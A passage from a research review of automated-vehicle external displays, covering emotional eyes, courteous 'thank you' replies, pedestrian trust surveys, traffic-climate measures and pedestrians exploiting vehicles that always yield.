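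That caution also makes the angry face look more effective than it was. Participants declined to cross in 82% of the trials with a neutral face and 87% of those with puffed cheeks, which Rouchitsas and Alm had chosen because the expression means nothing. The angry face's 96% is therefore only 9 to 14 percentage points higher than the rate for a face with no message. Compared with the neutral face, the smile had a larger effect than its failing score suggests, raising the share of trials in which participants were willing to cross from 18% to 76%.

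The experiment showed the head against a white background, with no car, road or braking, and participants responded with a mouse click. A real car's movement might have resolved their doubts about the smile. But a face behind a wet windscreen 30 metres away would be much harder to see than one filling a monitor.

*Smiles and Angry Faces vs. Nods and Head Shakes* (2023), a follow-up by the same pair, compared the two emotional expressions with the two head movements and measured the speed and accuracy of people's decisions. People decided faster with the smile and the angry face. Deciding quickly matters at a kerb, but it does not make the smile less ambiguous. Based on the two experiments, designers must choose between a signal that people grasp quickly and one that they can interpret in only one way.

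Other researchers are also divided over human-like signals. *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Automated Vehicles in Shared Spaces* notes that these signals make vehicles more likeable and trusted, but that it is still unclear whether they communicate more safely or efficiently than plain ones.

### What does an angry car want?

An emotion is a poor guide to action because the same expression can go with opposite intentions. For example, one earlier concept used a green happy face for a vehicle that was yielding and a red sad face for one that was not. Rouchitsas and Alm object that a sad face signals a need for help or comfort and so tends to draw people closer, which is dangerous if the vehicle is not going to stop. In the Sydney scene, a vehicle that had already stopped used sad eyes to ask people to move away.

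Anger has the same problem, though less obviously. An angry face may mean "I am angry", a comment on something that has already happened, or "do not cross", a prediction about what the vehicle will do. In Markkula and colleagues' terms, the first is appreciation-signalling and the second is movement-signalling. Rouchitsas and Alm had the second in mind. They reasoned that a driver who has to brake for a jaywalker gets angry, that an angry driver seems competitive and unwilling to give way, and that a pedestrian who sees the anger will therefore wait.

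In Wang and colleagues' study, the vehicle had already stopped when its eyes turned angry, several seconds after the pedestrian had blocked it. Half of the virtual reality group commented on this order of events, and they liked the delay because it made the anger look like a response. The same expression could have looked like a threat if it had appeared as the vehicle approached.

A pedestrian could misread a vehicle's anger in two ways. If they mistake a warning of what the vehicle will do for a comment on their behaviour, they might conclude that it has seen them and will stop anyway, as most angry drivers do. If they are standing in front of a stopped vehicle and mistake a comment for a warning, they might think it is about to drive at them. Some of the Sydney participants said that negative emotions should never suggest that the vehicle might cause harm.

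The crossing task does not distinguish between these interpretations. A participant who clicked "Not cross" on seeing the angry face may have expected the vehicle to keep going, or may not have wanted to walk in front of something that looked hostile. The response counts as correct either way. Researchers could separate the two reasons by also asking participants whether they expected the vehicle to stop.

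## Do emotional displays make a vehicle more trusted or accepted?

Eyes that show emotion can make an AV seem more sociable, at least to people watching videos. There is much less evidence that they make people trust it. Higher trust also doesn't always bring higher acceptance. In a survey of 731 people, respondents trusted a smiling virtual driver slightly more than a set of plain lights, but fewer wanted to see it on the road.

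### From social skills to acceptance

The argument for emotional displays is that people think a machine has social skills when it expresses emotion, and that this makes them more willing to accept it in the places they use. Researchers call this impression of social skill perceived sociability.

Both steps come from research on robots. In many of the articles that Wang, Hespanhol and Tomitsch reviewed, people saw expressive robots as having an inner life. A furry robot reminded participants of pets, and people described a drone with facial expressions as conscious and able to act on its own. A companion robot seemed friendly, warm and capable of forming bonds.

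One explanation is that people apply social rules to machines, for example by being polite to computers. Eyes may be enough to trigger this. PsyPost's *The presence of eyes affects perception of mind in robots* describes a study in which people were more likely to think a robot with eyes could act independently and have emotions. The participants all came from Western countries and saw only still, computer-generated images.

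Expressive robots can also bore people. In one of the reviewed studies, nearly half of the participants lost interest in slow, repetitive movements, and a home robot with a quiet voice and slow movements failed to engage some people. Pleasant, energetic emotions seem to work best for forming a connection, so a vehicle that acts sad while waiting behind two people who are chatting may not connect well with them.

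Feelings seem to affect what people think of self-driving cars. In a Washington State University survey of 323 people, excitement, pleasure and a belief in the technology's social benefits shaped opinions as much as understanding the technology did (Awan, 2025, *WSU study finds emotional responses are integral to people's attitudes*). An appealing display might therefore improve opinions of a vehicle, but the survey covered excitement about self-driving cars in general, not about displays.

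### Eyes in the headlights

The University of Sydney group applied the robot argument to cars. Wang, Wijenayake and colleagues (2023), in *My Eyes Speak*, noted that pedestrians in shared spaces tend to view AVs negatively and so do not readily accept them. The researchers designed emotional expressions for the headlight area, held focus groups with 12 experts, and then showed videos to 106 people online. They found that emotional eyes can make an AV seem more sociable. For its later animations, the group chose the eye style that had scored highest in earlier tests for likeability and conveying emotion.

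This supports the first step of the argument, that showing emotion makes a machine seem more sociable, for cars as well as robots. For the second step, that seeming sociable makes a machine more accepted, *My Eyes Speak* relies on the robot research. Social skills may matter less for a car, because it has to convince people that it will not hit them, while a small robot in a public place mostly has to avoid being a nuisance.

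Some emotions probably help more than others. *Emotional Expression in Low-Degrees-of-Freedom Robots* (2026) tested the expressions of Reachy Mini, a small robot with few moving parts. People rated it most sociable when it showed amusement (5.07 on average) and least sociable when it showed anger (2.66). The gap in warmth was wider, at 5.20 against 2.29. Positive expressions as a group scored higher than negative ones on both measures, but did not make the robot seem more alive.

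If cars follow the same pattern, angry eyes would make a vehicle seem less sociable and, by the same argument, less acceptable. Wang and colleagues (2024) knew of this risk when they gave their blocked vehicle angry eyes. They cite earlier work in which people accepted commanding robots less than polite ones but sometimes obeyed them more. Designers may have to choose between a vehicle that people like and one that gets people to move out of its way.

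### A virtual driver, a set of lights and a smart street

Bonneviot, Coeugnet and Brangier (2023) compared three ways of telling pedestrians that an AV will stop in *How to improve pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles*. The first was Alfy, the see-through bus driver who smiles and gestures from the windscreen. The second used LED bands on the windscreen and grille to show arrows, pedestrian symbols and a countdown. The third placed poles every five metres along the street and left the car unchanged. The poles had traffic lights and sensors and could make connected vehicles stop.

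The designs came from interviews with 42 people about what would help them trust an AV. One interviewee wanted an emoji on the front, "as if the car were a person".

In December 2021, 731 people in France completed the online survey. They first imagined crossing in front of an AV with no display, then watched videos of the three designs in varying order. These were their average ratings for an ordinary crossing, on scales from 1 to 6 except where noted:

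| Rating | No display | Alfy | LED bands | Smart poles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust that the vehicle will stop | 3.36 | 4.00 | 3.88 | 4.05 |
| Suspicion about whether it will stop | 4.31 | 3.58 | 3.74 | 3.67 |
| Feeling safe while crossing | 3.27 | 3.99 | 3.83 | 4.02 |
| Hesitation before crossing | 4.43 | 3.52 | 3.79 | 3.51 |
| Willingness to cross away from a crossing (for the poles, on a red light) | 2.38 | 2.82 | 2.71 | 2.34 |
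| Liking for the design (1 to 10) | n/a | 6.19 | 6.43 | 6.35 |
| Wish to see it introduced (1 to 10) | n/a | 6.46 | 6.76 | 6.60 |

All three designs raised trust by at least half a point over an AV with no display. Some of that gain may be due to question order, because everyone rated the AV with no display first and could then guess that the designs were meant to improve on it.

Alfy's lead over the lights is much smaller, at 0.12 points. It is statistically significant because the sample was large, but it is only about a tenth of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers differ. It also can't be attributed to Alfy's smile, since Alfy had a voice, gestures and colour-coded clothes too.

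People liked the lights more than Alfy and were keener to see them introduced, and 42% ranked Alfy last in preference. Alfy's advantage in trust also faded when people compared the designs directly. When ranking the designs by how much they would increase trust, 36% put Alfy last, slightly more than the third expected by chance.

Alfy did not clearly make people cross more safely either. Bonneviot and colleagues found no significant difference between Alfy and the lights in how people said they would cross. With either one, people were more willing to cross away from a pedestrian crossing than they were with the bare vehicle, which the researchers interpret as overtrust. In their abstract, they nonetheless credit human-like features with safer crossing, and an editorial, *Trust in Automated Vehicles*, repeats the claim.

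The survey also included a dangerous scene, in which a second car overtakes the stopped AV and the display warns the pedestrian not to cross. Participants rated how much this warning would make them want to cross on a scale from 1 to 6, and the averages were 3.35 for Alfy, 3.46 for the lights and 3.49 for the poles. All three are just below the midpoint of 3.5, so they lean slightly towards waiting, although the researchers concluded that people would, on average, cross despite the warning. The averages are still worryingly high for a situation in which stepping out could be fatal. Alfy's average was significantly lower than that of the poles, but not significantly lower than that of the lights.

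### Would a plain light do as well?

A display can raise trust without showing emotion. Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026), in *eHMI for All*, put 40 people in virtual reality as pedestrians, cyclists and drivers. Some of the AVs had a band of light that pulsed slowly when yielding. With the light, people in all three roles trusted the AVs more, felt safer and found the encounter less mentally demanding. So when an emotional display does better than no display, the emotion may not be the reason. To show that the emotion matters, researchers would have to compare the emotional display with a plain signal that carries the same information.

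Li and colleagues' test of a robotic tail came close to such a comparison. The videos showed four situations, each with six tail emotions and a text-only version. The tail made no significant difference to trust. Trust did vary with what the vehicle was doing. People rated their trust in a trapped delivery robot at 3.32 out of 5, and in a car trying to change lanes at 2.89. This is a weak test of emotional displays in general, because the sample was small and people seldom recognised the tail's emotions. A happy tail made the vehicle easier to understand than a sad one.

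Researchers at the University of Tokyo gave a cart eyes that showed attention instead of emotion. They covered its windscreen so that it seemed to have no driver, and controlled the eyes themselves (Choi, *Gazing Robotic Eyes on Autonomous Vehicles May Make Them Safer*). Participants in virtual reality encountered the vehicle both when it looked at them and when it did not, so that the researchers could judge how safely they behaved (CiTTi Magazine, *Study shows eyes on self driving cars could improve road safety*). The team concluded that the eyes could improve pedestrians' safety. Takeo Igarashi, one of the researchers, said they had concentrated on how the eyes moved and built the simplest version they could. The benefit came from knowing where the car was "looking", so the study provides little evidence about whether people want cars with faces.

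A display can also affect people's mood without expressing an emotion itself. *Designing Affective External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles to Interact with Pedestrians* (Wang, 2025) defines affective interfaces as those that convey or influence emotions. Wang and colleagues (2026) designed three displays to suit a particular pedestrian zone in Sydney. In one, the whole vehicle glowed. Another projected waves onto the ground, inspired by the glowing sea waves on the local coast. In the third, the paving responded as the vehicle passed. All three pulsed or moved in keeping with an ordinary light band that signalled the vehicle would stop.

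The 25 people who tried these displays in virtual reality felt safer when they also found the display attractive and the encounter pleasant, though an encounter can be pleasant without the vehicle appearing to have feelings. The direction of the effect is unclear, since an attractive display may reassure people, or people who already feel safe may enjoy it more.

### Why a sociable car may not be a trusted one

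People often like someone without relying on them, and pedestrians could likewise find a car with friendly eyes sociable but not trustworthy. Their trust in a vehicle depends mostly on whether they expect it to stop, which they judge from its braking.

Some people infer from a vehicle's expression that it is reliable. A few participants in the 2024 animation study thought the emotions showed that the vehicle was willing to take responsibility for its actions. That would explain how sociability could lead to trust, but it would be a bad reason to trust the vehicle. Software controls the eyes, so a vehicle with badly tuned brakes could display the same concern.

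These ratings are also weak evidence of lasting acceptance, because participants encountered each design for a few minutes at most, when anything unusual is likely to be interesting. Wang and colleagues (2024) cite observations on real streets which suggest that novelty influences how pedestrians treat AVs, and that longer exposure tends to build confidence and trust. Emotional eyes would have to increase trust beyond what people gain by getting used to the vehicles, and they might lose their appeal, as the slow robots did. An operator could test this by fitting eyes to the vehicles in one neighbourhood but not in a similar one, and asking residents of both what they think of the vehicles after six months.

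### Eeriness, distraction and pretence

According to the roboticist Masahiro Mori's "uncanny valley" hypothesis, people recoil from machines that look almost, but not quite, human. Bonneviot and colleagues therefore recommend making human-like displays unmistakably artificial. This unease might explain Alfy's low ranking, but the researchers did not ask participants whether he was eerie, and people may just have preferred familiar road symbols. Cartoon eyes look less human, so they should be less likely to unsettle people.

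Distraction is a more practical worry, since interpreting a car's emotional display takes a pedestrian's attention off the traffic. Four of the nine people who left useful comments on the robotic tail said it could be distracting or that they would rather rely on the text. Li and colleagues concluded that such a tail may be unsuitable for street crossings. The Sydney researchers suggest that one general negative expression could replace several. That would be quicker to read, but it would also remove the distinction between a sad plea and an angry warning.

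A deeper objection is that a car should not pretend to feel. A vehicle with fearful eyes is not afraid, but the robot research suggests that eyes encourage people to think it is. One reply is that people are not so easily fooled, since some of the Sydney participants saw through the display, just as people know that a machine playing a recorded "thank you" is not grateful. Another is that the courtesy comes from the people who made the car. Bonneviot and colleagues cite Parasuraman and Riley's view that trust in automation is really trust in its designers. On that view, a smile is sincere if the company has built the car to look after pedestrians.

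An emotional display can backfire when it contradicts the situation. One participant in the tail study compared a mismatched signal to someone who lies "but their body language gives it away", and said it could cause discomfort or even anger. A car that smiles while edging towards a pedestrian could provoke the same reaction. Designers can reduce that risk by having the braking software also control the face, so that the car smiles only when it is already yielding.

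## Do courteous messages and thanks improve the traffic climate?

A few words on the windscreen of an automated vehicle (AV) can thank a pedestrian as well as a face can. In a virtual reality experiment with 20 people, participants found an AV friendlier and more polite when it replied to their gestures, and they trusted it slightly more. It is still unclear whether courtesy improves the traffic climate, because researchers have so far tested it one encounter at a time.

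### What counts as prosocial behaviour?

Sahin, Mueller and colleagues (2021), in *Workshop on Prosocial Behavior in Future Mixed Traffic*, described prosocial behaviour as cooperating and acting in a way that benefits others, such as letting pedestrians cross. They wrote that the field had no systematic methods for studying it, and they wanted the workshop to discuss what prosocial behaviour people expect from AVs.

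*The Prosocial and Aggressive Driving Inventory (PADI)* (Harris, Houston and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 1,217 students about their own driving, using 17 items on prosocial driving and 12 on aggressive driving. Students who scored higher on prosocial driving reported fewer accidents and violations. Because the inventory relies on self-report, AVs cannot complete it, and it does not show how drivers come across to others.

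Harris and colleagues define prosocial driving as driving that may protect the well-being of others and promotes cooperation with them. Thanking someone does not protect anyone from injury, so it fits this definition only loosely. Şahin Ippoliti, Colley and colleagues (2025), in *SPAT*, include it by counting psychological comfort as well as physical safety.

Following the rules was a theme of the Oldenburg workshop, along with courtesy and apology, but people may not give a road user much credit for it. Some participants in Şahin Ippoliti and colleagues' survey commented that they simply expect it. They also did not think a pedestrian who insisted on having the right of way was aggressive. An AV that stops for a pedestrian is therefore doing a favour only if it has priority, which it does not have at a zebra crossing. Favours can also be risky, and participants pointed out that a kind driver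 who stops suddenly could cause an accident.

### Light projected onto the road

In *An Exploration of Prosocial Aspects of Communication Cues between Automated Vehicles and Pedestrians* (2020), Sadeghian, Hassenzahl and Eckoldt asked how "mindful" and "prosocial" an AV seems when it projects light onto the road. They used projections that designers had already suggested, so the study examined whether an ordinary cue can seem considerate, not whether adding courtesy improves a cue.

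According to the summary by Colley and colleagues, people trusted the projections and found them clear, adequate and effective. They rated the communication better where pedestrians were more vulnerable, such as at crossings without traffic lights. However, they rated it worse from the pedestrian's position than from the driver's, which is discouraging because it is meant to help pedestrians.

Sadeghian and colleagues used a dedicated traffic climate questionnaire, which Schade, Rößger and colleagues (2019) had developed for Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute in *Entwicklung und Überprüfung eines Instruments zur kontinuierlichen Erfassung des Verkehrsklimas*. This questionnaire is different from Özkan and Lajunen's scale. The institute wanted it for regular surveys of the general public, because many people felt that the climate on the roads had deteriorated and nobody had studied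 this scientifically.

In the German surveys, traffic climate means how road users perceive and judge their interactions with one another. *Verkehrsklima 2020* (2021) relies on self-reports because no suitable objective criteria exist. Similar questions about a single encounter could help designers compare two displays, but the answers would describe only that encounter, not the everyday traffic that the public surveys cover.

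Later work cites Sadeghian and colleagues to support a broader hope. Colley and colleagues, for example, write that manufacturers could "potentially create a better traffic climate" by making communication two-way, but they did not test this.

Lanzer and colleagues (2020) tested politeness more directly by comparing ways for an AV to address pedestrians at a crosswalk and someone blocking the street. Colley and colleagues report that the polite approach increased acceptance among both German and Chinese participants.

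### "Thank you" and "You're welcome"

The experiments by Sadeghian's and Lanzer's groups both had the vehicle communicate and the pedestrian receive. Colley and colleagues wanted to know what happens when the pedestrian gestures first and the vehicle replies. Their 20 participants, whose average age was about 26, stood at a virtual kerb in two scenarios:

- In the standing scenario, the participant did not want to cross and waved the AV through. The AV could reply "Thank you".
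- In the crossing scenario, the participant crossed and thanked the AV with a gesture. The AV could reply "You're welcome".

The replies appeared as German text on the windscreen. The AV displayed "Stopping" from 30 metres away whether or not it replied, so participants always knew it was going to stop. In half of the AV encounters, a group of virtual pedestrians stood on the opposite kerb. For comparison, participants also encountered a human driver who waved them across and answered their gesture.

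The standing scenario closely resembles the Sydney animation in which the vehicle's eyes turn happy after a pedestrian waves it through. Here, though, the participants made the gesture themselves, and the car replied in words. These were their average ratings, on 7-point scales except where noted:

| Rating | With reply | Without reply |
|---|---|---|
| Friendliness | 5.79 | 4.63 |
| Politeness | 5.61 | 4.38 |
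| Human-likeness | 3.81 | 2.95 |
| Appropriateness | 6.01 | 5.48 |
| Clarity | 6.25 | 5.78 |
| Naturalness (difference not significant) | 5.06 | 4.69 |
| Perceived safety (-3 to +3) | 2.60 | 2.32 |
| Developers' good intentions (1 to 5) | 4.02 | 3.81 |

The reply had its largest effects on politeness and friendliness. The gain in perceived safety was much smaller, partly because people already felt very safe without a reply, which left little room for improvement on the scale. Trust in the vehicle and in its communication also rose, but these effects were small, and the one for trust in the vehicle only just reached statistical significance. When the researchers compared all ten conditions at once, including the human driver, they found no significant differences in trust or perceived safety.

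Participants also thought the AV was more intelligent when it replied. Colley and colleagues call this a halo effect, in which one good quality makes people think better of unrelated ones. A text reply shows that the car recognised a gesture, so some of the extra credit is fair. But it isn't evidence of how well the car brakes or whether its developers care about pedestrians, yet participants' opinion of the developers also improved.

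The other pedestrians made little difference. Colley and colleagues had expected that gesturing to a car might feel odd in front of other people, and participants did rate the communication as slightly less polite when others were present (4.85 against 5.14). However, many said afterwards they had not consciously noticed anyone on the opposite kerb. The effect on clarity is uncertain because the paper's results section reports that bystanders made the communication clearer in the crossing scenario, while its discussion reports the opposite.

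Participants also found the AV's text more enjoyable and novel than the human driver's wave, though the driver seemed more human. This comparison favours the AV, because the questionnaire scores "inventive" above "conventional" and a driver's wave is a very conventional signal.

### Did people need the reply?

Nineteen of the 20 participants preferred a car that replied to one that only announced it was stopping, and all 20 ranked a car with no communication last. One said that "when the car says thank you, makes you happy."

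Participants were much less sure that they needed the reply. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated its necessity at 4.47, just above the midpoint, compared with 6.82 for the stopping message. Colley and colleagues' abstract nonetheless reports that people found the reply "highly necessary". Their data better fit the view that it was a pleasant extra.

The study's design probably increased the preference too. The researchers told participants to gesture at the car, which made them expect a response, and each person encountered the car both with and without replies. Some said that the silent car felt wrong once they had seen the one that replied. Someone who had only encountered silent AVs might not miss the reply, and Colley and colleagues acknowledge that pedestrians on a real street might not see it. In the crossing scenario, for example, a pedestrian who has thanked the car may already be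 looking at the opposite kerb.

Colley and colleagues conclude that replies are "socially acceptable", and Wang and colleagues, in *From Passersby to Placemaking*, cite the experiment as a sign that such feedback could make AVs more socially acceptable. The experiment did not measure social acceptability, although participants rated the idea of a reply as highly appropriate, at 6.06 out of 7. Social acceptability also depends on bystanders, and the experiment's only bystanders were computer-generated. A thank-you meant for one pedestrian might amuse or confuse others, particularly if they thought it was for them.

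### A scale for courtesy and aggression

Sahin and colleagues noted in 2021 that there was no common measure, which led some of them to build one. Şahin Ippoliti and colleagues presented the Situational Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior Perception in Traffic Scale (SPAT) at a conference in Brisbane in September 2025. Respondents judge another road user in a particular situation by choosing a point between two opposite words. Because the words do not refer to driving, respondents can judge a driver, a pedestrian, an AV or a delivery robot.

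The researchers started from words that they associated with prosocial behaviour and reduced them to 32 pairs with the help of a linguist and 23 volunteers. Then 318 people in the United States used the pairs to rate four imaginary encounters. In one, a driver who has the right of way stops with a smile so that a pedestrian can get out of heavy rain. In another, a driver speeds through a pedestrian crossing, splashes the person waiting there and looks at them mockingly. The other two scenes featured a considerate pedestrian and an aggressive one. Twelve pairs survived the statistical analysis, in three groups:

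| Group | Word pairs |
|---|---|
| Socialness | Cooperative/competitive, helpful/unhelpful, courteous/impolite, prosocial/antisocial |
| Awareness | Trustworthy/untrustworthy, mindful/mindless, thankful/ungrateful, aware/unaware, attentive/inattentive, acknowledging/ignoring |
| Predictability | Expected/unexpected, predictable/unpredictable |

"Thankful" is grouped with awareness rather than courtesy, so thanks may matter partly because they show that someone has noticed. One of Colley and colleagues' participants similarly liked the replies because the car had reacted to what they did. The grouping is weak evidence, though, because socialness and awareness were almost perfectly correlated for the considerate driver and pedestrian (0.96 and 0.99), so respondents hardly distinguished between being kind and being attentive.

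The considerate driver scored 6.69 out of 7 for socialness but only 3.66 for predictability, presumably because people do not expect a driver with priority to stop for them. This is a problem for designers of courteous AVs, because pedestrians may appreciate an unexpected favour but also need to know what the car will do next.

The survey's scenes were so extreme that almost any scale would have separated them, since one driver smiled and another soaked a pedestrian and laughed about it. In a harder test, 24 people drove their own cars towards a gap between parked vehicles that was too narrow for two cars, while a Wizard of Oz AV approached from the other side. An LED panel on the AV's grille was either off or showed moving bars to signal that the AV was slowing down or speeding up. The researchers explained the signals beforehand, and each driver went through the gap nine times.

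Drivers rated the AV's socialness at 4.84 on average with the panel off and significantly higher, at 5.53, when the bars signalled that it was slowing down. Its overall score also rose. Signalling that it was speeding up made it more predictable but not significantly more prosocial.

Drivers therefore saw the AV as considerate when it simply showed that it was giving way, without any thanks, smile or polite wording. The hidden driver also matched the car's speed to the signal, so the slowing itself may explain part of the improvement. The improvement was modest in any case, as the panel's three settings accounted for about 5% of the variation in overall scores.

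SPAT fills a gap by letting researchers use the same questions to compare a vehicle that thanks people with one that only announces it is stopping. So far it has been tested in one survey, whose respondents all lived in the United States, and one small trial, and it still needs validation in other languages. It also measures something much narrower than traffic climate, namely how behaviour comes across in a specific situation. As its designers intended, people's ratings in one scene did little to predict their ratings in another.

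### A vehicle that suits the place

A display can also be considerate by suiting the place where people encounter it. *From Passersby to Placemaking* describes a glowing vehicle, projected waves and responsive paving that Wang and colleagues designed for a pedestrian zone in Sydney. These designs are meant to help an AV fit into a place that people come to enjoy, rather than to thank anyone.

The 25 participants, 20 of whom often used the real space, watched a driverless passenger pod approach at about 7 km/h and stop two metres away. Every version had a pulsing cyan light band on the front, and one had nothing else. Participants already knew what the band meant, because the researchers had explained three times that the vehicle would stop and give way.

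Fourteen people said that the added displays reassured them by reinforcing this message. In the questionnaires, however, none of the three designs made people feel significantly safer than the plain light band did, and the glow made them feel less safe. People also rated the glow as less dependable and more arousing (more intense) than the plain band. All three designs seemed more novel than the band, and the paving gave people more pleasant feelings than the glow did.

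The paving was the favourite, with 12 participants ranking it first. Its average rank was 1.84 out of 4, ahead of the waves (2.32), the plain band (2.80) and the glow (3.04). Wang and colleagues report that people significantly preferred both the paving and the waves to the plain band, but by the standard formula these averages give a test statistic of about 13, not the 51 in the paper. A value of 13 is enough to show that people preferred the paving to the glow, but not that they preferred the waves to the plain band.

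The main problem with the glow was that some people misread it. Eight thought the vehicle was demanding to pass, although they had learned that the light meant it would stop. Several compared it to an emergency vehicle. The colour may have made this worse, since the researchers had changed the glow from cyan to blue to keep the light band visible against it.

One participant found the glowing vehicle polite but misunderstood its signal, taking it to mean "Excuse me, please move", as a stranger coming the other way on a pavement might say. A vehicle can therefore seem polite while conveying the opposite of what its designers intended, and a study that measured only politeness would count this as a success.

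Six participants felt the paving made the vehicle part of its surroundings, and seven thought the designers had deliberately tried to improve their experience. Nine thought the waves or the paving could affect how people there interact. One imagined continuing to chat with friends while keeping an eye on the vehicle. But these were predictions by people who were alone in a headset, and none of the questionnaires covered the atmosphere of the place.

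### From one encounter to a street

None of these experiments shows a change in the traffic climate on a street. Participants rated a projection, a reply, a driving manoeuvre or a light display, usually within minutes of seeing it. Sadeghian and colleagues came closest by using a traffic climate questionnaire, but they applied it to staged encounters, so the results do not show how people feel about the traffic where they live.

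In Germany's national survey, *Erfassung des Verkehrsklimas 2024*, Follmer, Heider and colleagues (2026) questioned 5,237 people online and combined eight of their answers into an index of traffic climate. The index fell from -0.04 in 2017 to -0.30 in 2020 and -0.47 in 2024, a decline they describe as slight. Pedestrians judged the climate more negatively than other road users did, and people in large urban areas judged it more negatively than people in the countryside.

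A city that had introduced courteous AVs in 2020 and followed this national trend would have found a worse climate four years later, even if the vehicles had helped. Researchers would have to survey residents of a similar area without these AVs for comparison. They would also need a third area where the same AVs ran without courteous messages, because careful driving could improve the climate by itself.

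Follmer and colleagues found that car drivers influence the traffic climate more than cyclists or pedestrians do, so a few courteous AVs among thousands of human drivers are unlikely to change it much. If AVs do become numerous enough, the way they drive may affect the climate more than their courteous messages. Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues, who interviewed people in the United States who encounter driverless cars on public roads, note that the way these cars drive can change how others behave. An AV that reliably gives way would also affect pedestrians who never look at the messages on its windscreen.

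## Do people behave better towards a vehicle that seems polite or vulnerable?

An AV that always stops for people is safe, but anyone who knows this can take advantage of it. Drivers can refuse to let it in, and pedestrians can step out in front of it. Some researchers hope that people will do this less if the vehicle seems to need their help. In an online survey, displays that elicited sympathy made drivers more willing to give way. It is less clear whether such displays would work on pedestrians, because the main experiments on pedestrians have tested risk and rules instead.

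### Why a vehicle that always gives way gets stuck

In the extreme case, which roboticists call the Freezing Robot Problem, people learn that a machine will stop for them, so they keep walking and it never gets to move. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* (Şahin, Hemesath and Boll, 2022) cites a field study in which people responded to an apparently driverless car with anything from playful curiosity to aggression, and some stepped in front of it on purpose. Some companies have tested unmarked AVs to avoid this, whereas Mercedes-Benz's turquoise lamps mark a car as automated.

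Şahin and colleagues describe the pedestrian's incentive as a game. A pedestrian and an AV are heading for the same spot, and each must decide whether to let the other go first. Gaining time is worth 1 and losing time is worth -1. A crash is worth -100 to the vehicle and -1,000 to the pedestrian. The numbers are made up, but they reflect that a crash is far worse than a delay.

| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian walks |
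|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle yields** | Vehicle -1, pedestrian -1 | Vehicle -1, pedestrian 1 |
| **Vehicle drives on** | Vehicle 1, pedestrian -1 | Vehicle -100, pedestrian -1,000 |

A pedestrian who waits always gets -1. If the vehicle yields with probability p, walking is better on average when

p × 1 + (1 - p) × (-1,000) > -1

Walking is the pedestrian's better choice only if the probability that the vehicle yields, p, is above 99.8%. A driver who yields 99 times out of 100 is therefore much too dangerous to walk out in front of. If an AV yields every time, walking is always the better choice.

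When the vehicle is certain to yield, walking beats waiting by 2 points. A fine or a bystander's disapproval could outweigh that advantage if the expected penalty were more than 2 points. Sympathy for the vehicle could also outweigh it. Suppose the pedestrian adds the vehicle's payoff, multiplied by a weight w, to their own. Walking is then worth 1 - w, and waiting while the vehicle drives on is worth -1 + w. Waiting is better only if w is greater than 1, which means the pedestrian cares more about the vehicle's time than their own.

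Few people are that generous to a car. But the vehicle may have more at stake, perhaps because it has been stuck for several minutes or its passenger is late. If its payoffs are 3 and -3 instead of 1 and -1, giving them a weight of just over one third is enough. So sympathy should work best when the vehicle has a good reason to go first, and politeness alone should have much less effect.

A pedestrian's politeness also achieves nothing if the vehicle doesn't detect it. If the pedestrian holds back and the vehicle yields anyway, both lose time, as the top-left cell of the table shows.

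*Expectation vs. Reality* (2024) finds that people's expectations can also encourage safe behaviour. It models a similar crossing as a "psychological game", in which payoffs depend partly on what the players expect, as when someone would feel bad about letting others down.

### Would pedestrians exploit it?

Şahin and colleagues tested the basic prediction on 36 people in virtual reality. Participants had to deliver a pizza across a busy street. After a first wave of vehicles there was a gap of about three seconds, and participants could either step out in front of the next vehicle or wait for the road to clear. Each delivery earned one point, or two if it was fast.

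The researchers told participants that AVs would always yield and that human drivers might not. Participants could gesture to a human driver to stop, which worked half the time. They also believed that being hit would end the game and cost them their bonus. These are the estimated chances that a participant stepped out:

| Situation | All trials | Equal crash risk |
|---|---|---|
| Automated vehicle | 73% | 71% |
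| Human-driven car | 26% | 72% |
| Participant alone | 38% | 81% |
| Police officer present | 16% | 36% |
| Mother and child waiting | 39% | 73% |
| Another person stepping out | 74% | 100% |

Participants were nearly three times as likely to step out in front of an AV, even though 32 of the 36 counted as prosocial on a standard measure of how people share with others. Considerate people may see no harm in making a car wait if it looks empty.

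The right-hand column leaves out trials in which participants could not know whether a human driver would stop. When the risk was equal, the difference between the two kinds of vehicle disappeared. This suggests that people were responding to the lack of danger and had nothing against AVs as such. The evidence is weaker than for the main result, because the researchers dropped 336 of the 860 trials, some because of what the participant had done.

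With the police officer, participants stepped out less than half as often, even though he intervened only half the time and crossing there was not illegal. But participants earned no points when he intervened, so the drop could reflect respect for the law, the wish to be paid, or both.

The researchers included a mother and child to see whether people behave better in front of others, but their presence made no difference overall. When the risk was equal, they seemed to restrain people's behaviour towards human-driven cars but not towards AVs. This was the only significant result among several such differences the researchers tested, so it could be due to chance. If it is real, social pressure protects an AV less than it protects a driver.

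### Replacing kindness with a small threat

Another approach is to make pedestrians less sure that the vehicle will stop. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tried this with a small, one-person self-driving vehicle. Its software followed a model called Sequential Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. In the model, each side repeatedly chooses to go fast or slow. Each becomes more likely to give way as they get closer, but never certain to.

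The 27 participants each crossed its path 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at only 0.2 metres per second and participants had to put a foot on every floor tile, which slowed them down. Of the 572 recorded moments when the two were on course to collide, pedestrians went first in 57% and the vehicle in 43%, so the vehicle did not freeze. But the experiment had no always-yielding vehicle for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the threat helped.

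The pedestrians behaved as if a collision were about as bad as a three-second delay. That would be implausible with a real car, but they knew that the vehicle was slow and that an operator on board could cut its power. The operator had to make three emergency stops, and all the participants involved said they had been testing the operator on purpose.

Soni and Fox suggest that the vehicle may not need to threaten a crash, because coming uncomfortably close might deter people enough. This would be easier to defend than accepting a tiny risk of hitting someone, since across a large fleet that risk would eventually lead to injuries. But it would still make walking near AVs less pleasant, while designers of friendly displays want the opposite.

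### Asking drivers for sympathy

University of Oldenburg researchers, who also ran the pizza experiment, have tried the friendlier approach too. In *Prosocial Interaction between Vulnerable Road Users and Automated Vehicles*, a plan for doctoral research, Sahin wanted to keep AVs from "overwaiting" at busy crossings. Sahin expected people to treat AVs less kindly than conventional vehicles.

In *Please, Go Ahead!* (2023), Sahin Ippoliti, Trilck and colleagues tested the idea on drivers. In an online survey, 90 people watched short videos of traffic situations in which an AV depended on a human driver's goodwill, and decided whether to let the AV go ahead. Some of the AVs had displays that imitated the informal cues drivers give one another and were meant to elicit sympathy.

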